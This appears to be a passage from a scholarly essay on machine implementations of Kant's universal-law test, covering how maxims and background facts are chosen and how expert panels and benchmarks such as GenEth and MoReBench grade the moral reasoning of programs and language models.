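The same reasoning applies to an ambulance driver who plans to use the siren on every trip. If data shows that most other drivers would start ignoring sirens, the plan fails.

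Data can include people's moral opinions. In some places, drivers think it is wrong to pull out into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and in others they expect it and make room. Kim and colleagues use these opinions in a separate principle about maximizing utility, where they help predict whether pulling out will cause an accident. This doesn't require assuming that the opinions are correct.

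I think the division of labour is right, but the formula doesn't quite achieve it, because it tests only for physical possibility. Even if every shop owner in the survey promised to install cameras, it would be physically possible for them not to, so the test proposition, read literally, is true and the theft passes. Kim and colleagues apparently mean that the thief could not *reasonably expect* to get away with it. But elsewhere they take possibility literally. They say a driver may brake when a pedestrian runs into the road, even though another car is following closely, because it is possible that the other car won't hit him, "even if this is improbable". Survey results show what is likely, so the formula would need a probability threshold before they could be used to decide a case.

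The formula can also permit an action by default, because the agent can rationally believe anything that rationality doesn't require him to deny. If nobody has collected data on shop owners, he may have no reason to deny that he would get away with the theft. But to be ethical, a plan that passes the generalization principle must also satisfy the utility principle and a third principle of respect for other people's autonomy. Murder violates the third principle, so Kim and colleagues can rule it out without arguing that murderers would lose their jobs to other murderers.

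Collecting the data would also be difficult. Nobody has observed a town where everyone steals whenever they can get away with it, so researchers would have to rely on people's predictions or extrapolate from smaller changes. Kim and colleagues don't address implementation, and they use logical notation without defining a proof system, so a theorem prover could not run their examples as written.

One advantage of their format for Sunday tennis is that reasons can include circumstances. If Karli's reasons are that she wants a court, that she is free on Sunday mornings and that the courts are empty then, they don't apply to people who are at church. Everyone they do apply to could play, and there might still be courts to spare. But if she leaves out that she is free on Sunday mornings, the reasons also apply to churchgoers who would like a game, and her plan fails.

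### Which facts to enter, and who chooses them

The variations on Olson's proofs suggest a rule for choosing facts. The user should enter general facts about causes, beliefs and institutions, and facts about what other people aim at. The user should leave facts about what particular people do or already have out of the imagined world. The universal law changes what people do, so their actions should not be held fixed. Their aims can stay the same, because the law only specifies how people pursue them. The user should also leave out moral claims, since the test would otherwise return the moral judgements the user had entered.

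With "most" in the trust fact, this rule gives the following results in FULL:

| Maxim | Verdict | Do Kantians agree? |
|---|---|---|
| False promise to get travel money | Impermissible | Yes |
| Murdering a rival to get a job and keep it | Impermissible | Yes |
| Never helping anyone, to have leisure | Impermissible | Yes |
| Honest promise, although Ben once lied | Permissible | Yes |
| Early train to Boston, although Ben drives | Permissible, if the train has room for everyone | Yes |
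| Playing tennis on Sunday to get a free court | Impermissible | No |
| Operating on a patient to save her life, although her untrained husband also wills to save her | Impermissible | No |

The last two errors come from general facts and other people's aims, which the rule requires the user to enter. To fix them, the user would have to change the maxim, for instance by adding that the surgeon is trained, because choosing facts more carefully won't help.

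The rule also leaves open how far back in time the universal law applies. Singh argues that the sleepless mother's own mother might have killed her, which assumes that the law covers earlier generations. If it also covers them in the marriage case, and the critics are right that reproduction would stop, the man who wants to marry a man would never have been born. He could not spend his life with anybody, so his maxim would fail for the same reason as the mother's. Anyone who accepts Singh's argument about the mother but rejects this one needs a reason for treating them differently.

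At present, whoever sets up the system makes these choices. Data on whether people trust promises or how many courts a town has can't show whether such facts belong in the test or how general a maxim should be. Kim and colleagues are open about this in the case of a self-driving ambulance, where the principle tests the reasons of the software's designer.

One safeguard would be to finalize a single list of facts for all maxims before anyone sees a verdict. A user could then no longer enter the fact about trust and leave out the one about tennis courts. But with both facts on the list, the program would always prohibit Sunday tennis.

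## Arguments over whether moral judgement must come first

Even if the list of facts is fixed in advance, the user still has to write the maxim. Olson claims that FULL can evaluate actions "without built-in moral intuition" if it has enough non-moral background knowledge. However, Herman and O'Neill argued long before him that people need moral judgement to describe an action properly, and Olson accepts that they may be right. If they are, his logic still depends on moral intuition, which comes from the user's input instead of the program.

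### The case that the test needs no moral judgement

The universal-law test does not list forbidden actions. FULL has no rule against lying or killing. It also has no ranking of actions, unlike Ganascia's Aristotelian program, which has a line that ranks a lie as better than a murder. The background facts in Olson's proofs contain no moral claims either.

The test can also produce verdicts that its user disagrees with. If a designer enters "do not harm", the program can only apply the designer's view of harm, and Olson points out that such a machine can't criticise its own axioms. In contrast, FULL prohibits Sunday tennis once the user enters a plain fact about tennis courts. This result is awkward for Kantians, but it is good evidence that the verdict did not come from the user's opinion of tennis.

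This independence would be valuable, because experimental philosophers have found that morally irrelevant features of a situation can change people's intuitions about it.

A defender of the test can accept that someone has to describe the action but deny that this requires moral judgement. To write Karli's maxim, a user needs to know what Karli is doing and why. The user can get both facts right before deciding whether lying is wrong.

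### Descriptions that leave out too much

If the user describes Karli's murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells, Olson's facts about murder don't apply to it. They would apply if the user classed destroying cells as a kind of murder, just as Olson classes false promises as a kind of promise, but then a surgeon who removes a tumour would also be a murderer. Jan's death can't be inferred from so vague a description, whatever background facts are added, so the user has to state whose cells they are and that Jan dies.

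Requiring the agent's principle to include every true fact would go too far the other way. Olson mentions Oedipus, who in the Greek legend marries Jocasta without knowing that she is his mother. "Oedipus marries his mother" is true, but it isn't the principle he takes himself to be acting on. But Karli knows that the cells are Jan. We might include only what the agent knows. This gives the right result for both of them, but Karli may also know Jan's shoe size, and the rule gives no reason to leave that out.

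The philosopher Jonathan Dancy turns this difficulty into a general objection. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, discusses his example of causing someone pain:

1. Causing pain is wrong.
2. If the pain is a legal punishment for an offence, causing it is not wrong.
3. If the court convicted an innocent person, causing it is wrong after all.

Learning that an act is a punishment reverses the verdict on it, and learning that the conviction was mistaken reverses the verdict again. Dancy argues that the categorical imperative can only test a finished maxim, so we can't use it to decide whether the maxim should mention either fact.

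### Descriptions written to pass

Adding facts to a maxim can distort the verdict as much as omitting them. John Doe's maxim of lying for easy money passes the universalizability test because it includes his name, and other liars could get the same result by including their birthday or the colour of their shoes. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection.

A program can't reject the name as false, and the obvious reason to call it irrelevant is that a person's name makes no moral difference to whether he may lie.

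### Herman's rules of moral salience

Herman's answer to Dancy's kind of objection is that a moral agent has been "trained to perceive situations in terms of their morally significant features". She calls what the agent has learned the rules of moral salience. Sanwoolu finds four main features in Herman's account:

- The rules pick out what needs moral attention, but they don't assign weights or decide what to do.
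- People learn them through moral education and socialisation.
- They shape how people perceive a situation.
- They are grounded in the moral law.

A programmer could approximate these rules with a checklist covering whether anybody dies, whether the plan depends on somebody's false belief, and whether the people affected agreed. The maxim would have to mention every feature on the list that is present. The program would then reject "destroys a collection of cells" because it omits Jan's death. The checklist is much weaker than a rule against harm, since it would require a surgeon's maxim to mention both the cut and the patient's consent but would not forbid the cut.

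But someone still has to choose the items, and they would include deaths and leave out shoe sizes because deaths matter morally. Herman can reply that the moral law supplies the list. For instance, a programmer might use the Formula of Humanity to pick out whatever affects people's capacity to set and pursue their own ends, and would then be relying on Kant's theory rather than on separate intuitions. Sanwoolu objects that Kant's texts don't solidly support grounding the rules in the moral law. The more pressing difficulty for a programmer is that a program would need the whole derivation, item by item.

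The checklist also doesn't exclude John Doe's name, because it specifies only what a maxim must contain. The programmer could ban everything that isn't on the list, but this would also exclude any relevant feature she had forgotten, such as a convicted person's innocence.

### O'Neill's underlying intentions

Singh takes her three-part format for maxims from O'Neill. In later work, O'Neill describes maxims as the underlying intentions that guide an agent's more specific ones. For example, someone who makes coffee for a new colleague may be acting on the maxim of making newcomers welcome, and would have made tea if there had been no coffee.

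This suggests a way to find the maxim without moral judgement. Change one detail at a time and ask what the agent would have done:

| Agent | Question | Likely answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Doe | Would he still lie for easy money if he had another name? | Yes | The name is not part of his maxim |
| Karli | Would she still destroy some of Jan's cells if Jan survived and stayed in the running for the job? | No | Her maxim is not about cells |
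| Tennis player | Would he play on Tuesdays if the courts were quiet then instead? | Yes | His maxim is to play when the courts are quiet |

All three results seem right, and the third avoids FULL's mistaken verdict on Sunday tennis. The answers are facts about the agent's psychology, so a program could use them if somebody supplied them. If the agent is software, a tester could change an input and see whether it still acts. People are harder to test. Kant doubted that we can ever be certain of our own motives, and a dishonest person will give whatever answers suit him.

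The method can also pass a maxim that is wrong. For example, a man might sincerely believe that being called John Doe entitles him to lie, and he would be honest under any other name. His maxim passes because the name really is part of his underlying intention.

The method also doesn't determine how general the maxim should be. If Karli would rather have bribed Jan to withdraw, killing is only one way to carry out a deeper intention to get rid of rivals by whatever means works. That intention might serve a deeper one, such as having a successful career, which seems harmless. Somebody has to decide which intention the maxim should describe, and may well choose the intention to kill because killing is what seems wrong.

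### Leaving circumstances out

Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent tailoring, though he plans to look for a safe way to put context back in. A user can still hide a condition inside the action, because FULL doesn't restrict which actions a user may define. For example, the action could be to make a false promise if your name is John Doe and otherwise earn the money honestly.

1. John's maxim is to follow the Doe rule in order to get travel money. He follows it by making a false promise.
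2. The universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money follows the Doe rule.
3. Few of them are called John Doe, so few of them make false promises.
4. If people stop believing promises only when most would-be borrowers make false ones, they still believe John's promise.
5. His plan still works, so the maxim is permissible.

Olson's fact about trust, as printed, would prohibit this maxim, but it can also prohibit honest borrowing. He could instead ban actions that contain conditions, but the surgeon's maxim needs the condition that the person operating has the training.

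### Measuring or learning what is relevant

Singh keeps circumstances in the maxim and suggests that future work could choose them with machine learning or with heuristics for "moral closeness", a term she doesn't define. In her example, an AI-operated drone must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory when shrapnel would probably harm civilians in the hospital next door. She wants an input parser, a program that turns a situation into a maxim, to produce the maxim of bombing a factory next to a hospital, when at war, in order to end the war soon.

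One measure of closeness with no moral content would keep a circumstance only if it affects whether the act achieves its goal. This measure correctly drops John Doe's name, which does not affect whether a lie brings in money. But it also drops the hospital, which does not affect whether destroying the factory shortens the war. To keep the hospital, a programmer would have to count harm to civilians as relevant for its own sake, which is a moral judgement.

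Keeping the hospital in the maxim might not change the verdict. On the practical reading, the program tests whether the bombing would still help end the war if everyone in that position did the same. The patients' deaths affect the result only if a further fact links them to the length of the war. A program probably needs the Formula of Humanity to condemn the bombing for what it does to the patients.

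Singh also suggests learning maxims from data, but the maxims would be only as good as the descriptions in the data. In her example of a man who marries another man, critics include "I am a man" in the maxim's circumstances, while Kantians include "I love him". A system would learn whichever version its training data used, so whoever chose the data would have settled the dispute, perhaps without noticing.

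### Transformers in place of practical judgement

Sanwoolu takes her answer to Dancy from Kant's account of practical judgement, the ability to decide whether a particular action falls under a general rule. Following the Kant scholar Sabina Vaccarino Bremner, she argues that particular facts can also lead an agent to revise the rule. Her example is an agent who has promised to give Toby $5,000, but only under duress:

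1. The agent starts with the maxim "I ought to always keep promises".
2. Practical judgement identifies the duress as relevant.
3. The agent revises the maxim to "breaking promises made under duress is acceptable".
4. The agent finds that this can be a universal law, and may keep the money.

The revised maxim already contains a verdict, because it calls the action acceptable. A maxim without a verdict would be "When someone has forced me to promise money, I will break the promise in order to keep the money". If everyone acted on it, nobody would bother to force such promises out of people. Likewise, if everyone broke *ordinary* promises to keep their money, nobody would accept those promises. In both cases the agent still has the money, and the promises he meant to break would no longer exist. The two maxims therefore seem to pass or fail the universal-law test together. Practical judgement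 has identified the coercion as the fact that matters, but the test does not use it.

Sanwoolu accepts that machines lack practical judgement but argues that transformers can play its role. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, calculate how much each word in a passage should influence the processing of the others. This lets them distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down", which Sanwoolu compares to placing a particular case under the right general concept. But understanding a word is only part of practical judgement. Kant and Constant both knew what "lie" meant but disagreed about whether the questioner's murderous purpose was relevant.

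She also tried an example. She told Google's Gemini model that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for his maxim and whether it could be universalized. She then asked for other possible maxims. In shortened form, Gemini gave these answers:

| Possible maxim | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy and resources | Fails |
| Use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient | Likely fails |
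| Use this oven because I can't afford a better one | Might pass or fail |
| Use this oven "this one time" and work towards a more sustainable solution | More likely to pass |

Sanwoolu takes the third answer as a sign that Gemini can simulate sensitivity to morally relevant facts. Gemini did introduce a fact that many people would consider relevant. But her prompt didn't mention Harry's finances or his reason for using the oven, so Gemini could not determine which maxim was his. The prompt also singled out the oven's inefficiency, so Sanwoolu had already made part of the choice she wanted the model to make.

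The fourth maxim resembles John Doe's. It is appealing partly because it says "this one time", but anyone could say that about each loaf. The exchange dates from 2024, so the quality of the answers is weak evidence of how newer models would do. But even a perfect model could not work out Harry's maxim from that prompt. It could ask him why he used the oven, or list the possible maxims and let a person choose.

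Sanwoolu acknowledges that Gemini judged Harry's maxims by their consequences, and she doesn't present it as a finished Kantian system. She proposes training a system by inverse reinforcement learning, in which it would observe someone who reasons as a Kantian and infer the goals behind that person's behaviour. This is difficult because the same behaviour can come from different maxims. A company might cut pollution out of duty or for publicity, for example. The trainers would also need to decide who counts as a good Kantian reasoner, presumably in part by looking at that person's verdicts. This may be a sensible way to give a machine moral judgement, but it gives up Olson's aim of doing without such judgement.

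### Whether a machine can be a Kantian agent

The objections so far are about whether a verdict is correct. Other objections are about whether a machine that reaches the right verdict is making a moral judgement or acting morally.

In *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Manna and Nath (2021) argue that a Kantian agent needs freedom of will and a faculty of choice. People can resist their inclinations and do something because it is their duty, whereas a machine carries out its program. They cite Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the same fair price as everyone else because it is good for business. He acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, and they think a machine can at most do the same. They add that a categorical imperative becomes a hypothetical one when programmers encode it, because the machine then follows it to achieve goals its programmers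 chose, such as making its users happy.

The shopkeeper example shows how limited this objection is. His motive gives his action no moral worth, but his price is still fair. Similarly, a program's proof that a false promise is impermissible remains valid even if the company that built the program wanted satisfied customers.

*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* argues that we should want robots that only simulate moral behaviour, not genuine moral agents. For Kant, the moral law is an "ought" only for beings who can break it. Engineers building a genuine moral agent would therefore have to make immoral behaviour possible, and the paper argues that we cannot morally want this.

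The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that developing Kantian machines would be anti-Kantian, because a Kantian agent has to be rational and free, while machine ethicists want machines that reliably behave well. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, agree that robots can't meet Kant's standards of moral agency. They think it is permissible to prevent robots from becoming moral persons, because the intention behind this is compatible with respect for human life and its rational nature.

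These arguments are about whether anyone should build such an agent, and a program that only checks maxims doesn't have to be one. They don't change the verdict on a false promise.

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, reject the common picture of an autonomous machine as one that sets its own agenda without ethical constraints. In the Kantian tradition, ethics is an internal constraint on an autonomous agent. On this view, we have less reason to fear that a truly autonomous machine would turn against us. But this view doesn't show that any machine has the freedom that Manna and Nath require.

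Schönecker raises another objection in his essay in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022), where he argues from moral feelings that practical reason cannot be artificial. Kant gives this argument some support, since he held that a person with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead. But a theorem prover can find the contradiction in a maxim without having feelings. Its lack of feeling would affect the correctness of its verdicts only if feeling were needed to notice what belongs in the maxim. Even then, a person could write the maxim and leave the machine to test it.

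### Alignment without moral agency

Sanwoolu concedes that machines are not moral agents in Kant's sense, but denies that they need to be. She defines alignment as getting AI systems to act according to moral values. A child can copy a parent's honesty before understanding why honesty matters. We also judge how well a sniffer dog does its job without blaming it when it misses drugs. She proposes that we treat AI systems as morally constrained but not morally accountable.

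This is a good reply to the objections about freedom, but Sanwoolu gives up more than she needs to. She restricts her proposal to the Formula of Universal Law because Kant's other formulas are tied to rationality and the will. She thinks this loses nothing, since Kant regarded his formulas as equivalent. Korsgaard's discussions of lying and of killing for revenge cast doubt on this, so a machine limited to the universal-law test could give wrong verdicts.

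The restriction also seems unnecessary. A machine doesn't need to have humanity in Kant's sense to check whether an action treats a person merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen's software already attempts this check, and the problems with its verdicts come from its definitions of "means" and "end", not from its lack of a will.

### Whose maxim the machine tests

A machine's lack of a will affects correctness when the machine itself is acting. If Manna and Nath are right that machines have no free will, a machine has no maxim of its own, and the universal-law test cannot be applied until someone supplies a person's maxim. Kim and colleagues do this for their self-driving ambulance by testing its designer's reasons.

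The verdict can change depending on who the maxim is attributed to. Olson's proof about never helping others would not apply if the user attributed the maxim to a machine that needed no help, but it would apply if the user attributed the same maxim to the machine's owner.

The same question arises with Singh's drone. Her maxim begins "When I am at war", and "I" presumably refers to the commander who sends the drone, or to the state the commander serves. A commander might order the strike to end the war soon or to take revenge. An input parser given only facts about the factory, the hospital and the drone could not determine which maxim to test.

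## Comparison with ethicists and expert-graded language models

Once a user has settled on a maxim and a list of facts, anyone can compare the program's verdict with what philosophers have published, or ask living philosophers to judge the same maxim. Singh and Olson both rely on publications. Singh says her tests evaluate how well her system "coheres with philosophical literature". Olson takes his three cases from the standard examples. He calls false promising and never helping "intuitively" impermissible, and murder for a job "clearly" impermissible. Neither reports asking a panel of Kant scholars to grade the verdicts.

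The advantage of published arguments over a panel is that they include reasons. In a footnote, Korsgaard explains what her argument implies if the murderer announces his intentions, a case most people would never think to ask about. But a programmer who works from the literature knows the expected answer before writing any code, and also chooses which philosopher to follow. The programmer can cite Korsgaard if the program permits lying to the murderer, or Kant if it forbids the lie. If panel members answer separately and without seeing the program's output, a researcher can measure how often they disagree with the program and with each other.

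### What three correct verdicts prove

Kantians agree with all three of Olson's proved verdicts, but all three are "impermissible", so a program that prints "impermissible" for every maxim would also match them. Such a program would get the surgeon's maxim wrong, but Olson calls that maxim permissible without giving a formal proof. Singh's cases are a better mix, because she forbids one maxim and permits two. A program that forbids everything would match only one of them. However, her permissions rest on assumptions that seem to contradict her own axiom.

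Even without this problem, three is a very small number. Suppose someone drew three maxims at random from a large collection, and the program judges a share *p* of that collection correctly. It gets all three right with probability *p* × *p* × *p*, so a program that guesses by tossing a coin would manage it once in eight attempts. A one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 5%:

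*p*³ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.37

Three successes therefore rule out, at this level of confidence, only programs that are right less than about 37% of the time. The same calculation for longer perfect runs gives:

| Correct verdicts in a row | Lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Olson picked well-known cases instead of drawing maxims at random, and he wrote the background facts for each one, so strictly speaking his results don't support even the 37%. A proof establishes its conclusion for certain, given the facts and rules, but the statistics concern how often the system would agree with Kantians on untested maxims.

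### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement we would expect from two graders whose answers are unrelated:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The seven maxims tried by hand with Olson's logic, with "most" in the fact about trust, make a convenient example:

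| | Kantians say wrong | Kantians say permissible |
|---|---|---|
| **FULL says impermissible** | 3 (false promise, murder for a job, never helping) | 2 (Sunday tennis, the surgeon) |
| **FULL says permissible** | 0 | 2 (honest promise, early train) |

1. FULL and the Kantians agree on five of the seven maxims, or 71%.
2. FULL calls five of the seven impermissible, and Kantians call three of them wrong. If these answers were unrelated, both would condemn a maxim with probability 5/7 × 3/7 = 15/49.
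3. Both would permit it with probability 2/7 × 4/7 = 8/49. Chance agreement is therefore 23/49, or 47%.
4. κ is (35/49 − 23/49) / (1 − 23/49) = 12/26, or about 0.46.

A program that forbids everything would agree with the Kantians on three of the seven maxims. Chance agreement would also be three in seven, so its κ would be 0. On Olson's own three cases, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%, so κ is 0/0, which is undefined. This is reasonable, because cases that all have the same correct answer can't show whether a program distinguishes right from wrong.

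The κ of 0.46 only illustrates the method. Critics devised the Sunday tennis case as a counterexample to the universal-law test, and a list with fewer such cases would give a higher κ. κ also weights all errors equally, although forbidding a game of tennis is a much less serious mistake than permitting a murder.

### GenEth and the "ethical Turing test"

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) put their system's answers to a panel of ethicists. The system compares two actions by how far each satisfies or violates a set of duties, and it learns how to choose between them from cases ethicists have already decided. It isn't Kantian, since it has no maxims and no universal-law test.

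One of these cases is about a car that can take over from its driver. The driver has been drifting in and out of his lane, with nothing ahead of him. An ethicist enters a number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies it and negative if the action violates it:

| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a collision | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 |
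| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm score 0 for both actions. The ethicist decides that the car should take control, and GenEth looks for a rule that gives the same answer. It starts with a rule that ranks every action above every other. It then raises the differences in duty scores that the rule requires until the rule no longer gives any answer the ethicist rejected. If one set of requirements can't cover all the cases, GenEth adds an alternative set.

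Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's results with what they call an ethical Turing test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. (They write that there were 28 questions in each area, but 140 answers from five people works out to 28 questions in all.) The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

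One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth on all 28 questions. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions. Without the project's ethicist, the agreement rate is 95 out of 112, or 85%.

A bigger problem is that 17 of the 28 questions were training cases. GenEth's rules have to fit every training case, so its answers to those 17 are the answers its trainers gave it. The other ethicists' agreement with those answers shows that ethicists agree with each other, but it is little evidence about GenEth. Only 11 questions were new. If they were a random sample, a perfect score by majority vote would give a lower bound of about 76%. But at least some of them were close variants of training cases. For example, one training case involved a driver greatly exceeding the speed limit, and a new question involved a driver mildly exceeding it.

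It is also hard to judge how much of the agreement is due to chance, because Anderson and Anderson report how many answers matched but, for most questions, don't say what the answers were. The car should take control in four of the six training cases for driving, so a program that always took control would get two thirds of them right.

The test also didn't expose a fault in the driving rule that a reader can find by hand. The rule ranks one action above another if it does better by at least 1 at staying in lane, *or* by at least 1 at preventing imminent harm, or if it meets any of three other conditions. Suppose a driver can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving his lane. The rule then ranks staying above swerving on the lane condition, and swerving above staying on the harm condition. None of the eight driving questions includes this conflict, so the ethicists had no chance to object. Anderson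 and Anderson do say that a rule learned from so few cases can't cover everything an assisted driving system might do, and that more cases would probably refine it.

They also expect that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would raise the score. Rewording may be fair if the ethicists misunderstood a question, but if researchers reword only the questions that produced disagreement, they are fitting the test to the system.

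The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health care worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. Under that policy, a Kantian program would give verdicts on false promising and murder for a job but not on the murderer at the door.

Anyone who repeats this test with Kant scholars will need to ask them whether each maxim is permissible and, separately, what the universal-law test implies about it on a stated reading. If the questionnaire asks only about permissibility, a program that faithfully follows Korsgaard's reading will lose marks for its verdict on killing for revenge.

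### How philosophers graded language models

Language models produce an argument along with a verdict, so experts can grade both. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write a rubric for each one. Another expert reviewed each rubric. About 64% of the experts had doctorates, and the others had a bachelor's or master's degree and relevant professional experience. Chiu and colleagues don't describe them as Kant specialists.

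In one dilemma, a climbing team in the Himalayas must decide whether to continue for the sake of medical research when a climber called Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 criteria, each weighted from −3 to +3. A response gains 3 points for weighing the research against a colleague's well-being and loses 3 for recommending that the team leave Alex behind.

Scores run from 0 to 100. Suppose a rubric has three criteria, with weights of +3, +2 and −3. A response that meets the +3 criterion, misses the +2 criterion and avoids the mistake described by the −3 criterion earns 6 of the 8 available points, for a score of 75.

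GPT-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, decided whether each response met each criterion. The philosophers did not grade most of the responses. To check the model's grading, Chiu and colleagues had two experts independently grade three models' responses to 100 dilemmas, a total of 7,176 yes-or-no decisions. Chiu and colleagues report agreement of κ = 0.75 between the experts, which they call excellent.

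The paper's table suggests a lower κ than the published one. It lists the experts' agreement as a macro-F1 of 74.94 out of 100. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for how well the graders' "yes" answers match and one for their "no" answers. If two graders say "yes" equally often, κ is exactly twice the macro-F1 minus 1, which is about 0.50 here. If the table compares the same two experts, as it appears to, the published κ may be the macro-F1 under the wrong name, and the experts' agreement would then be moderate. The AI judge's macro-F1 was 77.18, so it agreed with a human expert about as well as another human expert did. This check covered MoReBench's general dilemmas, so it doesn't show how reliably the judge applies Kantian criteria.

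### The Kantian scores

Chiu and colleagues also made a separate set of 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five moral theories, to test whether models can reason within a particular theory. For the Kantian dilemmas, the experts wrote rubrics using a short definition of Kantian deontology, and each model received the same definition in its prompt.

The definition includes claims that Kantians dispute. It presents the Formula of Universal Law and the Formula of Humanity as equivalent, although Korsgaard argues that the Formula of Humanity is stricter about lying. It also lists duties to obey the law, to develop one's talents and to promote other people's happiness. Olson needed a proof to derive a duty to help from the universal-law test, and Lindner and Bentzen's software couldn't handle the duty to develop one's talents. A language model can read both duties in the prompt. A high score therefore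 shows that a model can apply a summary of Kant's conclusions, which is easier than deriving them.

Fourteen models took part, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini that their makers have since replaced. The judge graded each model's final answer and, separately, its thinking trace, the working that the model writes before it answers. The average scores were:

| Theory | Final answers | Thinking traces |
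|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 77.4 | 65.9 |
| Bentham's act utilitarianism | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 73.5 | 58.0 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 73.1 | 62.6 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 68.8 | 56.7 |

In their thinking traces, the models did significantly better on Kantian deontology than on virtue ethics or contractarianism. Chiu and colleagues suggest that Kantian and utilitarian reasoning may be more common in the academic literature, or that training models on people's preferences may favour it. But each theory had its own 30 dilemmas and rubrics, so the Kantian average could also be higher because the experts wrote criteria that were easier to meet.

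Individual models' Kantian scores for final answers ranged from 70.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 81.3 for GPT-5. Answer length probably explains some of this difference. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 had the two lowest Kantian scores and also wrote the shortest answers in this set of dilemmas, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Length doesn't explain all of the difference, because GPT-5 scored highest with answers of below-average length.

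The scores for thinking traces depend on what companies disclose. Some companies release only a generated summary of a model's thinking, so the judge graded that instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.9 on Kantian deontology for its final answers but only 44.6 for its traces. This difference may be due more to the summaries than to how the model reasons.

A score of 77 also doesn't mean that a model is right 77% of the time. As a check, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the general dilemmas. These averaged 0.53, which is presumably 53 on the scale used for the models. The models' final answers to the general dilemmas averaged 72. Either the models reason better than trained philosophers, or the rubrics give more credit for mentioning many considerations than philosophers do when they have 500 words to make a case.

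### A dispute about the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench makes language models look worse than they are. The experts had the task of listing everything a good answer should consider, while the models had to write a single answer without seeing the list. Zhu and Lazar gave the models the experts' task instead. On 100 of the general dilemmas, they asked each model to write a rubric and had MoReBench's judge check how much of the human rubric it covered:

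| Model | Human rubric covered by the model's rubric | Original score for an open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the moral considerations that experts list. The small models' results are also a reason to doubt the measure, because LLaMA 3.1 8B covered more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it is far smaller and scored 18 points lower on open-ended answers. A model might match most rubrics with a long list of general considerations, such as everyone's safety and interests, without much understanding of the case.

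They also counted the considerations that appeared only in a model's rubric or only in the human one. Across 11 models, the models' rubrics had 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the human rubrics. GPT-5.4 had the highest ratio, at 4.44, but it also helped decide which considerations counted as unique, so some of its lead may come from judging its own work.

Their criticism of the human rubrics is more convincing. Chiu and colleagues told the experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their argument. According to Zhu and Lazar, 44% of the human rubrics break this rule, and rewriting them to follow it raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. The Himalayan rubric has some likely examples. It gives 3 points for conceding that Alex's friend Maya appears to want to push forward and 2 points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, though an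 excellent answer could mention neither.

The reanalysis covers general dilemmas, so we can't use it to estimate how much the Kantian scores would rise. But it is relevant to Herman's claim that people need moral training to notice what belongs in a maxim. If models can list the considerations that experts list, they might help a user notice that a maxim about "destroying a collection of cells" omits a death. They would still need a way to decide which considerations the agent's maxim should include, and a long list makes that decision harder.

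### Verdicts, reasons and recall

The ethicists in Anderson and Anderson's test compared choices and did not grade reasons, whereas MoReBench mainly grades reasons. Chiu and colleagues had a second group of experts answer the same 30 dilemmas but argue for the other conclusion. Their answers averaged 0.55, against 0.53 for the first group, and the difference was not statistically significant. So a response can score equally well whichever action it recommends. This suits dilemmas with no agreed answer, but a Kantian grading answers about the false promise would want both the right verdict and the right argument for it.

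A model's verdict can easily be correct when its argument is not, or the reverse. Suppose one model's answer is that Karli may not make a false promise because widespread lying would make credit expensive and leave everyone worse off. The verdict is correct, but the argument is the one Mill mistakenly attributed to Kant. Another model's answer might accurately explain that Karli's plan depends on trust that would disappear if everyone did the same, but conclude that she may go ahead because only a few people will. Under a single score for agreement, the first model would pass and the second would fail, although the second model's argument is closer to Kant's until its last step.

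A grader also cannot assume that the argument a model prints produced its verdict. Chiu and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's thinking trace with one written by an expert. The three models they tested changed their choice in less than 10% of cases when the expert's reasoning supported the action they had already chosen, and in 81% to 92% of cases when it supported the other action. This is good evidence that the reasoning affects the answer. It also means that these models will usually follow whichever competent argument they are given, so a model's well-argued response is weak evidence that it would reject an equally good argument for the other side.

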